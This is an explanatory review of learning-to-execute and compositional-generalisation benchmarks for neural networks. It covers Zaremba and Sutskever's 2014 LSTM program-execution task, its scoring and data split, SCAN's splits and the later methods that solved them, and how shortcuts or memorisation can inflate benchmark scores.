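# Testing neural networks on unfamiliar programs: what learning-to-execute benchmarks can and cannot show

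## What a test on unfamiliar programs is meant to show

Learning to execute is a machine-learning task in which a neural network receives the text of a computer program and, without running it, has to predict either the final output or every step leading to it. Wojciech Zaremba and Ilya Sutskever introduced the task in 2014 with small recurrent networks, which read their input one symbol at a time. Researchers now give versions of it to large language models.

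Programs make good test material because a programming language has an exact semantics, a set of rules that determine what every program in the language does when run. Researchers can generate as many test programs as they like and get the right answers from an interpreter, the software that runs them. A network that predicts these answers correctly may have learned the rules, or it may have learned regularities that hold only in its training programs. Both can produce correct predictions on familiar programs, so researchers keep some kinds of programs out of training and check whether the network's predictions stay correct on them.

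### One program and four networks

Take a program that adds 2 to x, n times:

```
1  x = 3
2  n = 4
3  while n > 0:
4      x = x + 2
5      n = n - 1
6  print(x)
```

The program prints 11. Its variable state is the current value of each variable; after one pass through the loop, x is 5 and n is 3. Control flow is the order in which statements run, as determined by branches and loops. Here, line 3 determines whether execution enters the loop or moves to line 6. The execution trace is the ordered list of statements the program runs, often with the variable values after each. This program's trace has 16 steps: lines 1 and 2, then lines 3, 4 and 5 four times, then line 3 once more and line 6. The semantics defines what happens at each step. For example, an assignment evaluates its right-hand side and stores the result under the name on the left.

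Suppose four networks are trained on the same programs. Some are loops of this form, with x starting anywhere from 0 to 99 and n from 0 to 5. There are 600 such loops, and 500 of them are used for training. The other training programs have an `if` statement outside any loop.

- The lookup table stores each training program with its output.
- The five-pass network carries out the loop body as written, but it has only five internal stages, one for each pass, and stops there.
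- The formula network picks out x and n and computes x + 2n.
- The step-by-step network applies the language's rules to one statement after another until the program ends.

All four are perfect on the training programs. The lookup table fails on the 100 loop programs left out of training, which combine x and n in new ways, because it has no entry for them. The five-pass network fails when n is set to 40, where the program prints 83 but the network outputs 13. The formula network fails if a tester puts line 4 under the condition `if x < 8`. Then x climbs from 3 to 9 and stays there, but the formula still gives 11.

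| | New constants | 40 passes | Branch inside the loop, 4 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | fails | fails | fails |
| Five-pass network | passes | fails | passes |
| Formula network | passes | passes | fails |
| Step-by-step network | passes | passes | passes |

These tests can't be ranked from easy to hard, because the five-pass network handles the branch but fails on length, and the formula network does the opposite. On the original program, the formula network and the step-by-step network give the same output for every n from zero up, so correct outputs at any length don't show which process produced them. A negative n would distinguish the two networks, since the loop then never starts and x keeps its value, but a tester has to think of trying it. A network with a separate formula for each of several loop shapes would pass the branch test too.

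Trained networks do behave in such ways. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) studied transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, on machines with finitely many states, where each new state depends on the previous state and the next input symbol. The obvious way to follow such a machine for T steps is to use one layer per step. They define a shortcut as a solution that produces the same states but whose number of layers grows more slowly than T. They proved that about log T layers always suffice. The network merges neighbouring steps into one combined step, then merges the combined steps, and so on. Their definition also includes a fixed-depth network that memorises the answer to every possible input, though it would have to be enormously wide.

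Such a shortcut is exact for every input of the length in question. In discussions of benchmarks, "shortcut" also means, more broadly, any procedure that gives right answers on some inputs without following the language's rules in general, and the formula network is a shortcut in that sense. The shortcuts that Liu and colleagues found in trained transformers fit both senses, because they generalised poorly to sequence lengths not seen in training.

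In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to work out the order of a set of objects after a series of reshuffles, then examined how the models did it. Each model learned one of two mechanisms. One merges neighbouring reshuffles in a hierarchy. The other first works out whether the total number of swaps is even or odd, which rules out half the possible orders, and then determines which of the remaining orders is correct. Li and colleagues found no evidence that the models simulated the reshuffles step by step. Which mechanism a model learned was largely a matter of chance, but it sometimes made a large difference on long sequences.

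Researchers can disagree about how much two processes must differ to count as different. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes networks that learn to add numbers on a 12-hour clock face (8 + 6 = 2) using one of two distinct algorithms, depending on details of their architecture. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), both kinds of network carry out the same abstract algorithm and differ only at a lower level. A claim that a network "follows the rules" therefore needs to specify the level of description.

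### What a tester can change

The split is the rule that decides which examples go into training and which go into the test. An in-distribution test uses new examples generated the same way as the training examples, like the 100 loop programs above. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses examples generated differently in a stated way, like the loop with 40 passes.

*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022), a review of 449 papers on language processing, defines an out-of-distribution test as one where the joint probability p(x, y) of an input x and its correct output y differs between training and test. That probability is the product of p(x), how often each input occurs, and p(y|x), how likely each output is for a given input. Testing on longer loops than those in training changes p(x) but not p(y|x), because the programming language's rules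 stay the same. For decades the field relied on random splits, where neither changes, and the review collects studies in which models that scored excellently on such splits turned out to rely on simple heuristics or memorisation.

The most common OOD design for programs is a complexity split. *Learning to Execute Programs with Instruction Pointer Attention Graph Neural Networks* (Bieber, Sutton and colleagues, 2020) gives its general form and applies it by training on short programs and testing on long ones. A function c(x) measures the complexity of program x, and C is a chosen threshold. The model is trained on programs with c(x) ≤ C and tested on those with c(x) > C. In the example above, c is the number of passes through the loop and C is 5.

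Everything then hangs on the choice of c, and some changes are not a matter of complexity at all. A tester can vary:

- number values, for instance x starting at 5,000 when training stopped at 99;
- program length, the amount of text;
- trace length, the number of steps (with n = 40 the program keeps its six lines, but its trace grows from 16 steps to 124);
- nesting and control-flow structure, such as a loop inside a loop or an `if` inside a `while`;
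- the number of variables whose values the network must carry along;
- symbol meanings, for instance a `+` that now stands for subtraction, so that the program above prints −5.

Unlike the other changes, a change in symbol meanings alters p(y|x), so the same program text has a different correct output. The other changes tend to occur together. A generator that writes longer programs will usually also produce more variables, deeper nesting and longer traces, and unless researchers control for this, they can't identify a single cause for a drop in the score.

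### Systematicity and compositionality

The idea that new combinations of old parts reveal what a learner has learned is older than these benchmarks. It is usually traced to *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, a 1988 article in which the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn attacked neural networks as models of the mind. They observed that anyone who can say in English that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. They named this property systematicity, meaning that the ability to understand some sentences is tied to the ability to understand certain others. They contrasted it with learning a language from a huge phrase book, where someone could memorise the entry for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" and have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat.

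Their explanation was that sentences and thoughts have parts, and that a part contributes roughly the same meaning wherever it occurs. This is the principle of compositionality, by which the meaning of a complex expression depends on the meanings of its parts and on how the grammar combines them. English has exceptions, such as "kick the bucket", but a programming language has far fewer, since what a `while` loop does follows from its condition and its body, whatever they contain. A learner that knows the rules for `while` and `if` needs no further rule for an `if` inside a `while`, so the branch test above is fair. Systematic generalisation means handling new combinations of known parts because one has learned the rules for combining them. SCAN, a 2018 dataset of simple navigation commands, has a split for testing this, which withholds certain combinations of familiar words from training.

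Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that nothing in a network's design ensures that it will be systematic, because nothing makes it represent "John", "loves" and "the girl" as reusable parts. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) summarises two standard replies from connectionists, who defend networks. They say that specialised networks can be more systematic than the critics claimed, and that people are less systematic than the critics claimed. Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) give a related reply in *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*. They call generalisation "not a binary question" and ask under what conditions it appears. They trained a network to move about a simulated room and follow instructions such as finding something that is *not* a box. After training on the negation of 6 words, the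 network had perfect training accuracy but was right on only 40% of negations of held-out words, which is below chance. Its accuracy on held-out words was 60% with 40 training words and 78% with 100.

If generalisation comes in degrees, a score means little unless we know how new the test items were. Hadley (1992), in *Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning*, proposed a scale with three levels. A weakly systematic network handles new sentences after seeing every word in every grammatical position during training. A quasi-systematic network can also handle a word inside an embedded clause, but only if it has seen that word in the same position in a simple sentence. A strongly systematic network can handle words in positions where they never occurred in training.

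Hadley applied the scale to a network that interpreted 97% of 250 new sentences correctly. The experimenters had apparently drawn the 250 at random from 2,000 possible sentences. Each noun or verb filled a given position in 200 of the 2,000, so a random draw would almost certainly have left some of those 200 in the training set. The result therefore showed only weak systematicity. The same reasoning applies to any random split of generated programs. To test for strong systematicity, experimenters might train a network on programs in which a certain variable is only ever a loop counter, then test it on programs in which that variable is a number to be added.

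The dispute continues. Griffiths and colleagues argue that modern networks show compositional abilities comparable to people's when both are held to the same empirical standards, though they grant that a gap remains. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, reply that the original argument was about more than behaviour. They imagine minds whose language has exactly four sentences, *aRa*, *aRb*, *bRa* and *bRb*. A list of the four sentences would reproduce the behaviour perfectly but would not explain why every such mind has all four and not three. They also tested a network that Griffiths's co-author Brenden Lake had helped develop to answer the challenge, and found that it struggled with rules only slightly outside its training distribution.

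A benchmark can contribute to the behavioural half of this argument. For the other half, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) distinguishes outcome compositionality, where inputs and outputs look compositional, from process compositionality, where the system performs the corresponding computations. The formula network has outcome compositionality over a limited range of programs, but it lacks process compositionality.

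### Scoring

Most benchmarks score outputs by exact match, which counts an answer only if it is identical to the correct one. Answering 82 instead of 83 earns no credit. Traces can be scored in more ways. Under teacher forcing, the scorer gives the network the correct earlier symbols or steps before each prediction, so a mistake in one step doesn't carry over to the next. Whole-trace accuracy is the share of traces in which every step is correct.

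These measures can differ widely for the same network. Suppose a network gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent. It will complete about 85% of 16-step traces without a mistake, but only about 29% of 124-step traces, even though it applies each rule equally well in both.

### The inference and its two gaps

All these tests rely on the inference that a network that succeeds on unfamiliar programs has learned the semantics of the language. Bieber and colleagues say this almost in those words, regarding success on more complex programs as an indication that a model is "getting it right for the right reasons", because it has learned something meaningful about the language. In the wider literature, Hupkes and colleagues find a shared presupposition that a model that has truly learned a task should be able to perform it in settings that differ from training. Even if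 this is true, it does not follow that a model that succeeds in such settings has learned the task, as the benchmark inference requires.

A network that uses a shortcut may also pass. The formula network succeeds on the 40-pass test, and the network that Bieber and colleagues built did well on their split while using fewer steps than the true trace contains. Success is evidence that a network learned the rules only to the extent that the rival explanations would have led to failure, and we have to work out which rivals those are for each test.

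A model that has learned the rules may still fail the test because it lacks memory, computation or attention. Fodor and Pylyshyn made this point about people. Hardly anyone can parse "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", yet people often do better on hard sentences when they have more time or pencil and paper, which suggests that they know the rules but lack the working memory to apply them. Griffiths and colleagues think that similar arguments may apply to some neural network failures on long inputs. A poor result can also reflect the training data. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) warn in *Compositionality decomposed* that a model trained on natural text may fail a test of compositionality because the text did too little to encourage compositional learning.

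A network's failures are harder to blame on limited resources than a person's are. Fodor and Pylyshyn noted that one can give a conventional computer more memory without changing its program, whereas adding units to a network changes the connections that do the computing. Similarly, one cannot add a sixth stage to the five-pass network without changing the rest of it. The nearest equivalent to giving a person pencil and paper is letting a model write down its intermediate results. Liu and colleagues found that transformers trained to do so readily learned the step-by-step solution. But that experiment changed the training as well as the working space, so it does not show that the networks that failed at new lengths had already learned the rules.

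## Learning to Execute, 2014: test programs drawn like the training programs

Zaremba and Sutskever (2014) introduced the first learning-to-execute benchmark in *Learning to Execute* to find out how much a recurrent network could learn in practice. They chose program evaluation because people had long thought it too complex for neural networks. They held out individual programs for testing, but no particular kind of program. The same generator produced the training and test programs, so this is an in-distribution test.

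### The network and its programs

The network was an LSTM (long short-term memory), a type of recurrent network that can retain information over many steps. It reads one character at a time and maintains a list of numbers called memory cells. After each character it updates every cell by the rule

c_new = f × c_old + i × g

Here g is a candidate value, and f and i are gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1. The network computes all three from the current input and its previous state. With f near 1 and i near 0, a cell keeps its old contents. Zaremba and Sutskever used two layers of 400 units, with about 2.5 million parameters (adjustable numbers). After reading a program, the network produced the output character by character, ending with a full stop.

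At the start of training, the network has no information about what the characters mean, such as that "+" stands for addition or that 7 comes after 6. Zaremba and Sutskever point out that consistently swapping every character for another would make the task no harder. The network can learn about the language only from pairs of programs and outputs.

The programs use Python syntax and six operations: addition, subtraction, multiplication, assignment, `if` and `for`. Each ends by printing one number. This program, written in the same style, prints 6575:

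```
k=3150
for x in range(6):
    k+=425
m=(k-1200)
print((m+2075))
```

Two parameters set the difficulty. *Length* is the maximum number of digits in the program's numbers, not the amount of program text. *Nesting* is the number of times the generator combines operations. The program above has length 4 and nesting 3.

An LSTM reads the program only once and does a fixed amount of work per character, so Zaremba and Sutskever used only programs that a single left-to-right pass can evaluate with constant memory. They excluded nested loops and capped both the number of loop iterations and one of the two factors in each multiplication at four times the length parameter.

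This limits what even a perfect score could show. In the examples Zaremba and Sutskever printed, every loop adds or subtracts the same amount on each pass, so the loop above, for example, comes to k + 6 × 425. A network that reads the loop once has little opportunity to work through six passes separately. If it gets the answer right, it has more likely learned something like the formula network's x + 2n than step-by-step execution. Models that write out their steps don't have this restriction. One is a small transformer that Xu, Yang and colleagues trained on random programs and tested on human-written ones in *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (2026).

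### Four training curricula

Zaremba and Sutskever had trouble training the network at first, so they compared four curricula, or rules for choosing the difficulty of the training programs. The target difficulty is length a and nesting b.

- The baseline trains only on programs at the target difficulty.
- The naive curriculum begins with length 1 and nesting 1. It raises the length by one whenever learning stalls. Once the length reaches a, it raises the nesting by one and starts again from length 1.
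- The mixed curriculum picks a random length up to a and a random nesting up to b for each program.
- The combined curriculum takes each program from either the naive or the mixed curriculum.

The combined curriculum outperformed the baseline at every length and nesting level. The naive curriculum, which teaches easy material first, sometimes did worse than the baseline.

Zaremba and Sutskever's explanation is that a network storing only five-digit numbers spreads them over all of its memory, because nothing in training rewards leaving part of it free. To store six-digit numbers, it then has to compress what it has already learned, and training may fail to do this. The combined curriculum includes some hard programs from the start, which makes the network less likely to fill its memory with easy ones. The researchers inferred this hypothesis from the ranking of the curricula and did not measure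 how the network used its memory cells.

Learning to Execute tested every curriculum on programs no harder than the target difficulty. The curricula changed how well the network learned the training distribution, but the scores don't measure its performance on programs outside that distribution.

### What the scores count

Accuracy fell as length and nesting increased. On a separate task, adding two numbers, the combined curriculum reached 99% for nine-digit numbers. The chance level was 8.3%, or one in twelve, because each output character is one of ten digits, a minus sign or a full stop. These percentages therefore count correct characters, not whole answers. If errors were independent, 99% per character would mean about 90% of the nine-digit sums were entirely correct.

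The scoring also used teacher forcing, so the network predicted each character from the correct preceding ones, even when its own predictions had been wrong. For 15982788 + 54043908, which is 70026696, the network trained with the mixed curriculum answered 60026696. Its first digit was wrong, but it was given the correct 7 before predicting the second. Counting the full stop, it got eight of the nine characters right, although its answer was off by ten million. Without teacher forcing, it would have had to continue from its own 6, and the printed digits don't show what it would have written next.

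Teacher forcing can even conceal a wrong choice of branch. One program ends with this line:

```
print((124798 if a>326533 else 576599))
```

By then a is far below zero, so the answer is 576599. The baseline network predicted 176599. It seems to have started copying the wrong number, 124798, and switched to the right one when the scorer gave it the correct 5. Counting the full stop, it got six of seven characters right even though it had apparently taken the wrong branch. Zaremba and Sutskever caution that a sample with an early error and correct later digits needs careful interpretation.

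*Gated Feedback Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) reused the task and its character scoring, and found the same decline with longer numbers and deeper nesting. Two later papers stopped supplying the correct characters at test time. In one of them, *Universal Transformers* (2018), an LSTM got 53% of characters right on programs with nesting up to 2 and length up to 5, but only 12% of whole answers. The best model in that comparison, a transformer that applies the same layer repeatedly, got 89% of characters and 63% of whole answers. On addition, the LSTM got 83% of characters and 11% of whole answers.

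Santoro, Faulkner and colleagues (2018), in *Relational recurrent neural networks*, got much better results from an LSTM, which predicted 99.8% of characters correctly on addition and 66.1% on full programs at nesting 2 and length 5. They used larger networks and a mixed curriculum, whereas the LSTM in *Universal Transformers* was trained without a curriculum. These two setups and the 2014 one differ too much to show how many points teacher forcing added to the original scores. But the gap between 53% of characters and 12% of programs shows that a character score can be much higher than the share of programs a network gets right.

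### The split

Zaremba and Sutskever assigned each program to the training, validation or test set based on its text. They used a hash function to turn the text into an arbitrary-looking whole number, then divided that number by 3. The remainder determined the set. Identical programs have the same hash, so no test program could also appear in training.

But changing one character changes the hash, so `c=2060; print((c-4387))` and `d=2060; print((d-4387))` can end up on opposite sides of the split even though they do the same thing. About 60 programs differ from `print((5997-738))` in a single digit, and the hash would assign roughly 20 of them to training. The network may not have seen them, because the generator produces only some of the roughly 100 million subtractions of numbers up to 10,000.

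Repeated fragments are a bigger problem than repeated whole programs. There are only 10,000 ways to pair two numbers from 00 to 99. If we split additions of eight-digit numbers into two-digit blocks, a training set of 100,000 additions contains each pair about 40 times on average. A network could memorize all these small sums and meet no new ones in the test.

The split therefore rules out the possibility that the network answers from a lookup table of whole programs, which its size already makes implausible for long numbers. The network could still use stored fragments, formulas for common loop shapes or estimates of the answer's size, because the test programs have the same statistics as the training programs. Hadley raised the same problem with randomly drawn sentences in 1992.

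### The printed errors

Zaremba and Sutskever printed many of their networks' predictions. For 5997 − 738, where the target is 5259, they were:

| Curriculum | Prediction | Digits right |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5101 | 1 of 4 |
| Naive | 5101 | 1 of 4 |
| Mixed | 5249 | 3 of 4 |
| Combined | 5229 | 3 of 4 |

All four answers have the right number of digits and the right first digit, which each network had to predict without help. This suggests that the networks estimated the size of the result, as a person might by subtracting 700 from 6,000, and were unreliable on the remaining digits. A network might also, for example, have learned column subtraction but handle borrowing badly. None of the four simply ignored borrowing here, because that would have given 5269.

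A wrong digit in a subtraction doesn't tell us whether the network got the rule wrong or lost some digits from memory before it needed them. Zaremba and Sutskever also had LSTMs copy out sequences of digits, and showing the sequence twice improved accuracy, though the second showing added no information. The rule for copying is trivial, so memory clearly limited these networks.

Conditionals look much better. All four networks correctly gave 7200 for this program:

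```
d=8640;
print((7135 if 6710>((d+7080)*14) else 7200))
```

A network can answer correctly without calculating that the right-hand side of the comparison is 220,080. It only has to detect that the product is far larger than 6,710, then copy a number from the program text. For two numbers drawn evenly from 1 to 1,000,000, even the crude rule of comparing only the hundred-thousands digits, and guessing when they are equal, is right about 95% of the time. A network that chose the branch at random and copied perfectly would still get half of such answers exactly right.

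The difference between copying and calculating is clear in the 20 programs printed in the paper with numbers of up to six digits and nesting of 1 or 2. The network trained with the combined curriculum got six exactly right. Three of these just print a number, such as `print(1508)`, and the other three are conditionals whose answer is already in the text. The network got the remaining 14 wrong, all of which required it to calculate a new output. For example, it predicted 885920 for 678740 + 203140, which is 881880.

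Yet when Zaremba and Sutskever trained the same kind of network on addition alone, again with the combined curriculum, it got all ten of the six-digit sums printed in the paper right. The errors on programs therefore don't show that an LSTM can't add six-digit numbers. The printed samples are too few to give reliable accuracy rates, and they don't show how the successful network added.

### How far a wrong method can get

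Zaremba and Sutskever discussed this problem in the "Critique" section of their paper. They argued that a network would have to understand the operations exactly to predict perfectly, but could make imperfect predictions in many ways, including by relying heavily on memorisation. The claim about perfect prediction is too strong, since a formula can also be perfect on a limited class of programs. The claim about imperfect prediction applies directly to their results, and they illustrated it with two faulty ways of adding.

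One is to add each column separately and ignore carries. This correctly gives 6779 for 4231 + 2548. For 4237 + 2548 it gives 6775 instead of 6785, because it writes the 5 of 7 + 8 = 15 and drops the 1. Three of the four digits are still right.

The other method is to memorise all sums of two-digit numbers and add longer numbers in two-digit blocks. This works for 4237 + 2548, where the memorised sums are 37 + 48 = 85 and 42 + 25 = 67. It fails for 4267 + 2548, because it drops the carry between the blocks and gives 6715 instead of 6815.

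We can calculate how often these methods succeed when every digit from 0 to 9 is equally likely. The units column produces a carry 45% of the time, and columns further left do so nearly half the time. For four-digit numbers, scoring the four columns separately, this gives:

| Method | Digits right | Whole sums right |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring all carries | 63.9% | 16.6% |
| Stored two-digit sums | 86.4% | 50.5% |
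| Ordinary addition | 100% | 100% |

Both faulty methods score far above the 8.3% chance level, and the second would look quite good on a benchmark that counts characters.

Even a network that scores 99% on nine-digit numbers could be using a faulty method. Suppose it works out each carry by looking only at the next two columns to the right. It gets a carry wrong only if each of those columns adds up to 9 and a carry comes in from further right, which happens about once in 200 cases. It would get about 99.7% of the digits right on random nine-digit sums. But for 444,444,445 + 555,555,555 it would answer 999,999,000 instead of 1,000,000,000. Random test sums seldom contain such long chains of carries, so a tester would have to include them on purpose.

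Zaremba and Sutskever themselves wrote, "We do not know how heavily our model relies on memorization", and said that finding out would take a large discrepancy between training and test data. Zaremba was more definite in *Learning Algorithms from Data* (2016), where he wrote that neural networks rarely learn the perfect solution but can "compensate for their lack of true understanding with memorization". For addition, he measured success by whether a model answered correctly on inputs outside the range of its training data.

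By that standard, ordinary LSTMs did badly. In *Universal Transformers*, an LSTM trained to add on sequences of 40 symbols got 8% of characters and no whole answers right on sequences of 400, which is no better than guessing. The Neural GPU, which Sutskever and Łukasz Kaiser introduced in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (2015), got a perfect score on the same task, though it needed a special training curriculum. A network can therefore learn from examples how to add on sequences ten times as long as those it trained on. In 2020, Bieber and colleagues applied the same idea to programs, training on short ones and testing on longer ones.

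## SCAN: commands recombined in ways absent from training

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2018) introduced SCAN, a dataset of short navigation commands that a network has to translate into sequences of actions. For example, "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. The commands are much simpler than Python programs, but Lake and Baroni made the test data differ from the training data in several ways, of the kind that Zaremba and Sutskever had thought necessary.

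### A language of 20,910 commands

SCAN has 13 words and six actions: WALK, LOOK, RUN, JUMP, LTURN (turn left) and RTURN (turn right). A small set of rules determines how every command translates into actions. Below, T(x) is the translation of x, u is one of the four verbs, and x and y are phrases.

```
T(jump)            = JUMP
T(u left)          = LTURN T(u)
T(u opposite left) = LTURN LTURN T(u)
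T(u around left)   = LTURN T(u) LTURN T(u) LTURN T(u) LTURN T(u)
T(x twice)         = T(x) T(x)
T(x thrice)        = T(x) T(x) T(x)
T(x and y)         = T(x) T(y)
T(x after y)       = T(y) T(x)
```

"Right" works like "left", and the other verbs work like "jump", except for "turn", which has its own rules. For example, "turn around left" means four left turns.

Take "jump left twice after walk opposite right":

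1. "After" puts the second phrase first, which gives T(walk opposite right) T(jump left twice).
2. T(walk opposite right) is RTURN RTURN WALK.
3. T(jump left twice) is T(jump left) T(jump left), or LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP.
4. The full answer is RTURN RTURN WALK LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP.

Translating a SCAN command into actions is close to executing a tiny program. The translation rules serve as the semantics, "thrice" is a loop with a fixed count, and "and" puts two statements in order. But SCAN has no variables or branches, so a network never has to track a changing value.

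SCAN's command language is finite. It has 34 basic phrases, such as "jump around left". Each can stand alone or be followed by "twice" or "thrice", which makes 102 phrases. A command is either one of these phrases or two of them joined by "and" or "after", so there are 102 + 2 × 102² = 20,910 possible commands.

### The same networks on four splits

Lake and Baroni tested 180 recurrent designs, training each five times. In each design, one network reads the command and a second produces the actions. They scored each action sequence by exact match. An LSTM with two layers of 200 units did best overall.

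| Split | Training commands | Test commands | Best overall | Best on this split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | a random 80% | the other 20% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Length | 16,990 with up to 22 actions | 3,920 with 24 to 48 actions | 13.8% | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" | "turn left" alone, and all commands without it | 1,208 longer commands containing it | 90.0% | 90.3% |
| "Jump" | "jump" alone, and all commands without it | 7,706 longer commands containing it | 0.08% | 1.2% |

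The overall-best network got about 93% on the random split when it trained on only 4% of the commands, and about 54% when it trained on 2%. Even the 2% sample contained every phrase without "and" or "after" that the test commands used, on average eight times. A network that stored the 102 such phrases and learned to join them would answer all 20,910 commands without any rule for "twice" or "around". High accuracy on the random split therefore doesn't show that a network has learned every rule, just as high accuracy on the 2014 split couldn't rule out stored fragments.

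In SCAN's length split, eight phrases, such as "jump around left thrice", never occur in training because each needs 24 actions by itself, more than any training command needs. A network that stored the other 94 phrases and joined them perfectly would get 776 of the 3,920 test commands right, or 19.8%. All 776 have eight or nine words, the only command lengths at which the overall-best network succeeded. That network did worse than perfect joining would, however, and its accuracy dropped sharply between 25 and 26 actions.

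The networks failed partly because they stopped too early. When Lake and Baroni prevented them from ending an answer before it reached the correct length, the accuracy of the overall-best network rose from 13.8% to 23.6%, and that of the best network for this split rose from 20.8% to 60.2%. Convolutional networks, which process neighbouring words together, have a more basic limitation. *CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs* (2019) reports that they scored near 0%. They learned a separate code for each position in a sequence, and the codes did not work beyond the training lengths, so such a network could fail even if it had learned every rule.

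### Why "jump" is harder than "turn left"

Both splits that hold out a command still include that command by itself in training, and Lake and Baroni repeated it until it made up about 10% of the training examples. But LTURN also occurs in the answers to many other training commands, such as "walk left", whereas JUMP occurs only in the answer to "jump".

In *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022) changed the meaning of "jump" to WALK in both training and test. "Jump" was as rare as before, but its action was now familiar, and a transformer got nearly everything right. Much of the original failure therefore came from an output symbol that the network had never had to produce in combination with others.

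Lake and Baroni also found that their network represented "run" and "look" similarly (a cosine similarity of 0.73, where 1 means the vectors point the same way), but it did not represent "jump" like the other verbs, and the closest match for "jump" scored only 0.15. Adding eight longer "jump" commands to training brought accuracy on the rest to 38.3%, and adding 32 brought it to 88.4%. A learner that applied a general rule for verbs would not need so many examples.

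Even the 90% accuracy on "turn left" does not seem to come from following rules. In a typical run, the overall-best network made 45 errors, all on commands that joined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to another command. It correctly translated "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left".

The fairness of the "jump" split is debatable. In *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019), Russin, Jo and colleagues point out that a learner that has never seen "jump" with an adverb could reasonably conclude that "jump twice" is not a valid command. Lake and Baroni had already argued that the training data include "twice" with every other verb, and that people generalise from such evidence. In 2018 they only suspected that people would find SCAN easy. When they later tested 25 people on a similar made-up language,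 the answers followed the rules 80.7% of the time, so a perfect score is more than these people achieved on average.

### Familiar words in new combinations

The "jump" result might simply mean that networks are slow to learn a new word. In *Rearranging the Familiar*, Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018) therefore withheld from training certain combinations of words, each of which the network had practised thoroughly. They used the LSTM that performed best overall in the original experiments.

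| Withheld from training | Examples still in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "jump around right" | "walk around right", "jump around left" | 98.4% |
| any verb with "opposite right" | "jump opposite left", "walk right" | 47.6% |
| any verb with "right" directly after it | "jump left", "walk around right" | 23.5% |
| any verb with "around right" | "jump around left", "walk right" | 2.5% |

The network could extend "around right" from three verbs to a fourth, and in a further experiment training with one verb was almost enough. It could not work out "around right" from "around left" and "right". Length alone doesn't explain this failure, because the network also failed on commands as short as "run right". Length may contribute, since "opposite right", with two turns, was easier than "around right", with four.

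The errors are more informative than the scores. The network correctly translated "jump right after walk around right", but for "walk around right" alone it changed one of the four right turns to a left turn. Translating the long command by the rules includes translating the short one. Accuracy rose gradually as Loula and colleagues added examples of "around right" with one verb, reaching about 70% with 64 examples and peaking at 512. They concluded that the network was accumulating evidence about specific cases.

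SCAN's published rules list "around left" and "around right" separately, so a network that never sees "around right" has to infer a missing rule from the symmetry between left and right. This requires more than applying rules it has already seen used. The same problem would arise if a tester withheld all `for` loops from training and expected a network to work them out from `while` loops.

### Good scores without much composition

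Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018), in *Jump to better conclusions*, argued that SCAN can make networks look better than they are. Its action sequences have few internal dependencies, so a network can track its place in the command and translate one part at a time, with little need to remember what it has already produced.

To test this, Bastings and colleagues removed the connections that feed each output back into the network before it produces the next one. They also reversed the task in NACS, where the network receives the actions and has to produce a command that yields them. Earlier outputs matter in this task. For example, four left turns can be "turn around left" or "turn opposite left twice", so whether the network should stop after "left" or add "twice" depends on which words it has already produced. They accepted any command that produced the right actions.

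These are the results for a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a relative of the LSTM, with attention, a mechanism that lets it look back at individual input words:

| | SCAN, random | NACS, random | SCAN, "turn left" | NACS, "turn left" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete network | 100% | 99.8% | 59.1% | 55.9% |
| Feedback removed | 100% | 51.2% | 90.8% | 16.9% |

Removing the feedback didn't hurt the network on SCAN's random split and greatly improved its score on "turn left", but it severely hurt its performance on NACS. A network can therefore score higher on SCAN by being too simple for other tasks. This doesn't explain away low SCAN scores, though. On the "jump" split, the complete GRU got 12.5% on SCAN and nothing right on NACS.

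The missing dependencies also limit the comparison with programs. In a loop containing `x = x + 2`, each new value of x depends on the previous one, so moving a pointer through the text would not be enough to compute it.

### How researchers solved the splits

Russin and colleagues built a network that handles word meaning and word order in separate streams. One stream translates each word without any information about its neighbours. The other processes the words in order and determines which word the network attends to at each step, but it can't affect the translation directly. Once the network has learned how attention moves for "walk twice", it can use the same pattern for "jump twice" and take JUMP from the first stream.

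Over 25 runs, this network's median accuracy on "jump" was 91.0%, with a mean of 78.4% because some runs failed badly. When Russin and colleagues let information about word order into the first stream, the mean fell to 42.3%. On the length split, the network's accuracy was only 15.2%. The design assumes that a word's translation does not depend on its context. This is true of "jump" in SCAN but not of a variable in a program, whose value depends on the statements that ran before.

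Patel and colleagues changed the training data rather than the network architecture. They added invented verbs that follow the same rules as "walk", without making the training set larger. "Jump" still appeared only by itself, yet ordinary LSTMs and transformers scored close to perfect on the unchanged test. Lake (2019), in *Compositional generalization through meta sequence-to-sequence learning*, had tried 20 extra verbs with an ordinary LSTM and reached only 12.3% accuracy. Patel and colleagues used up to about 100 verbs and tuned the size of their networks, because they found that larger ones tended to overfit.

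**Changing what the words mean during training.** Lake's main method was meta-learning, in which a network trains on many small tasks so that it learns how to solve new ones. Each task, or episode, assigns the verbs different actions, so "jump" may mean RUN in one episode and LOOK in another. Because the network can't store a fixed meaning, it has to work out the meaning from the examples in the episode and combine it with "twice" or "around". The method scored 99.95% on the "jump" test and 99.96% on "around right", but 16.6% on the length test.

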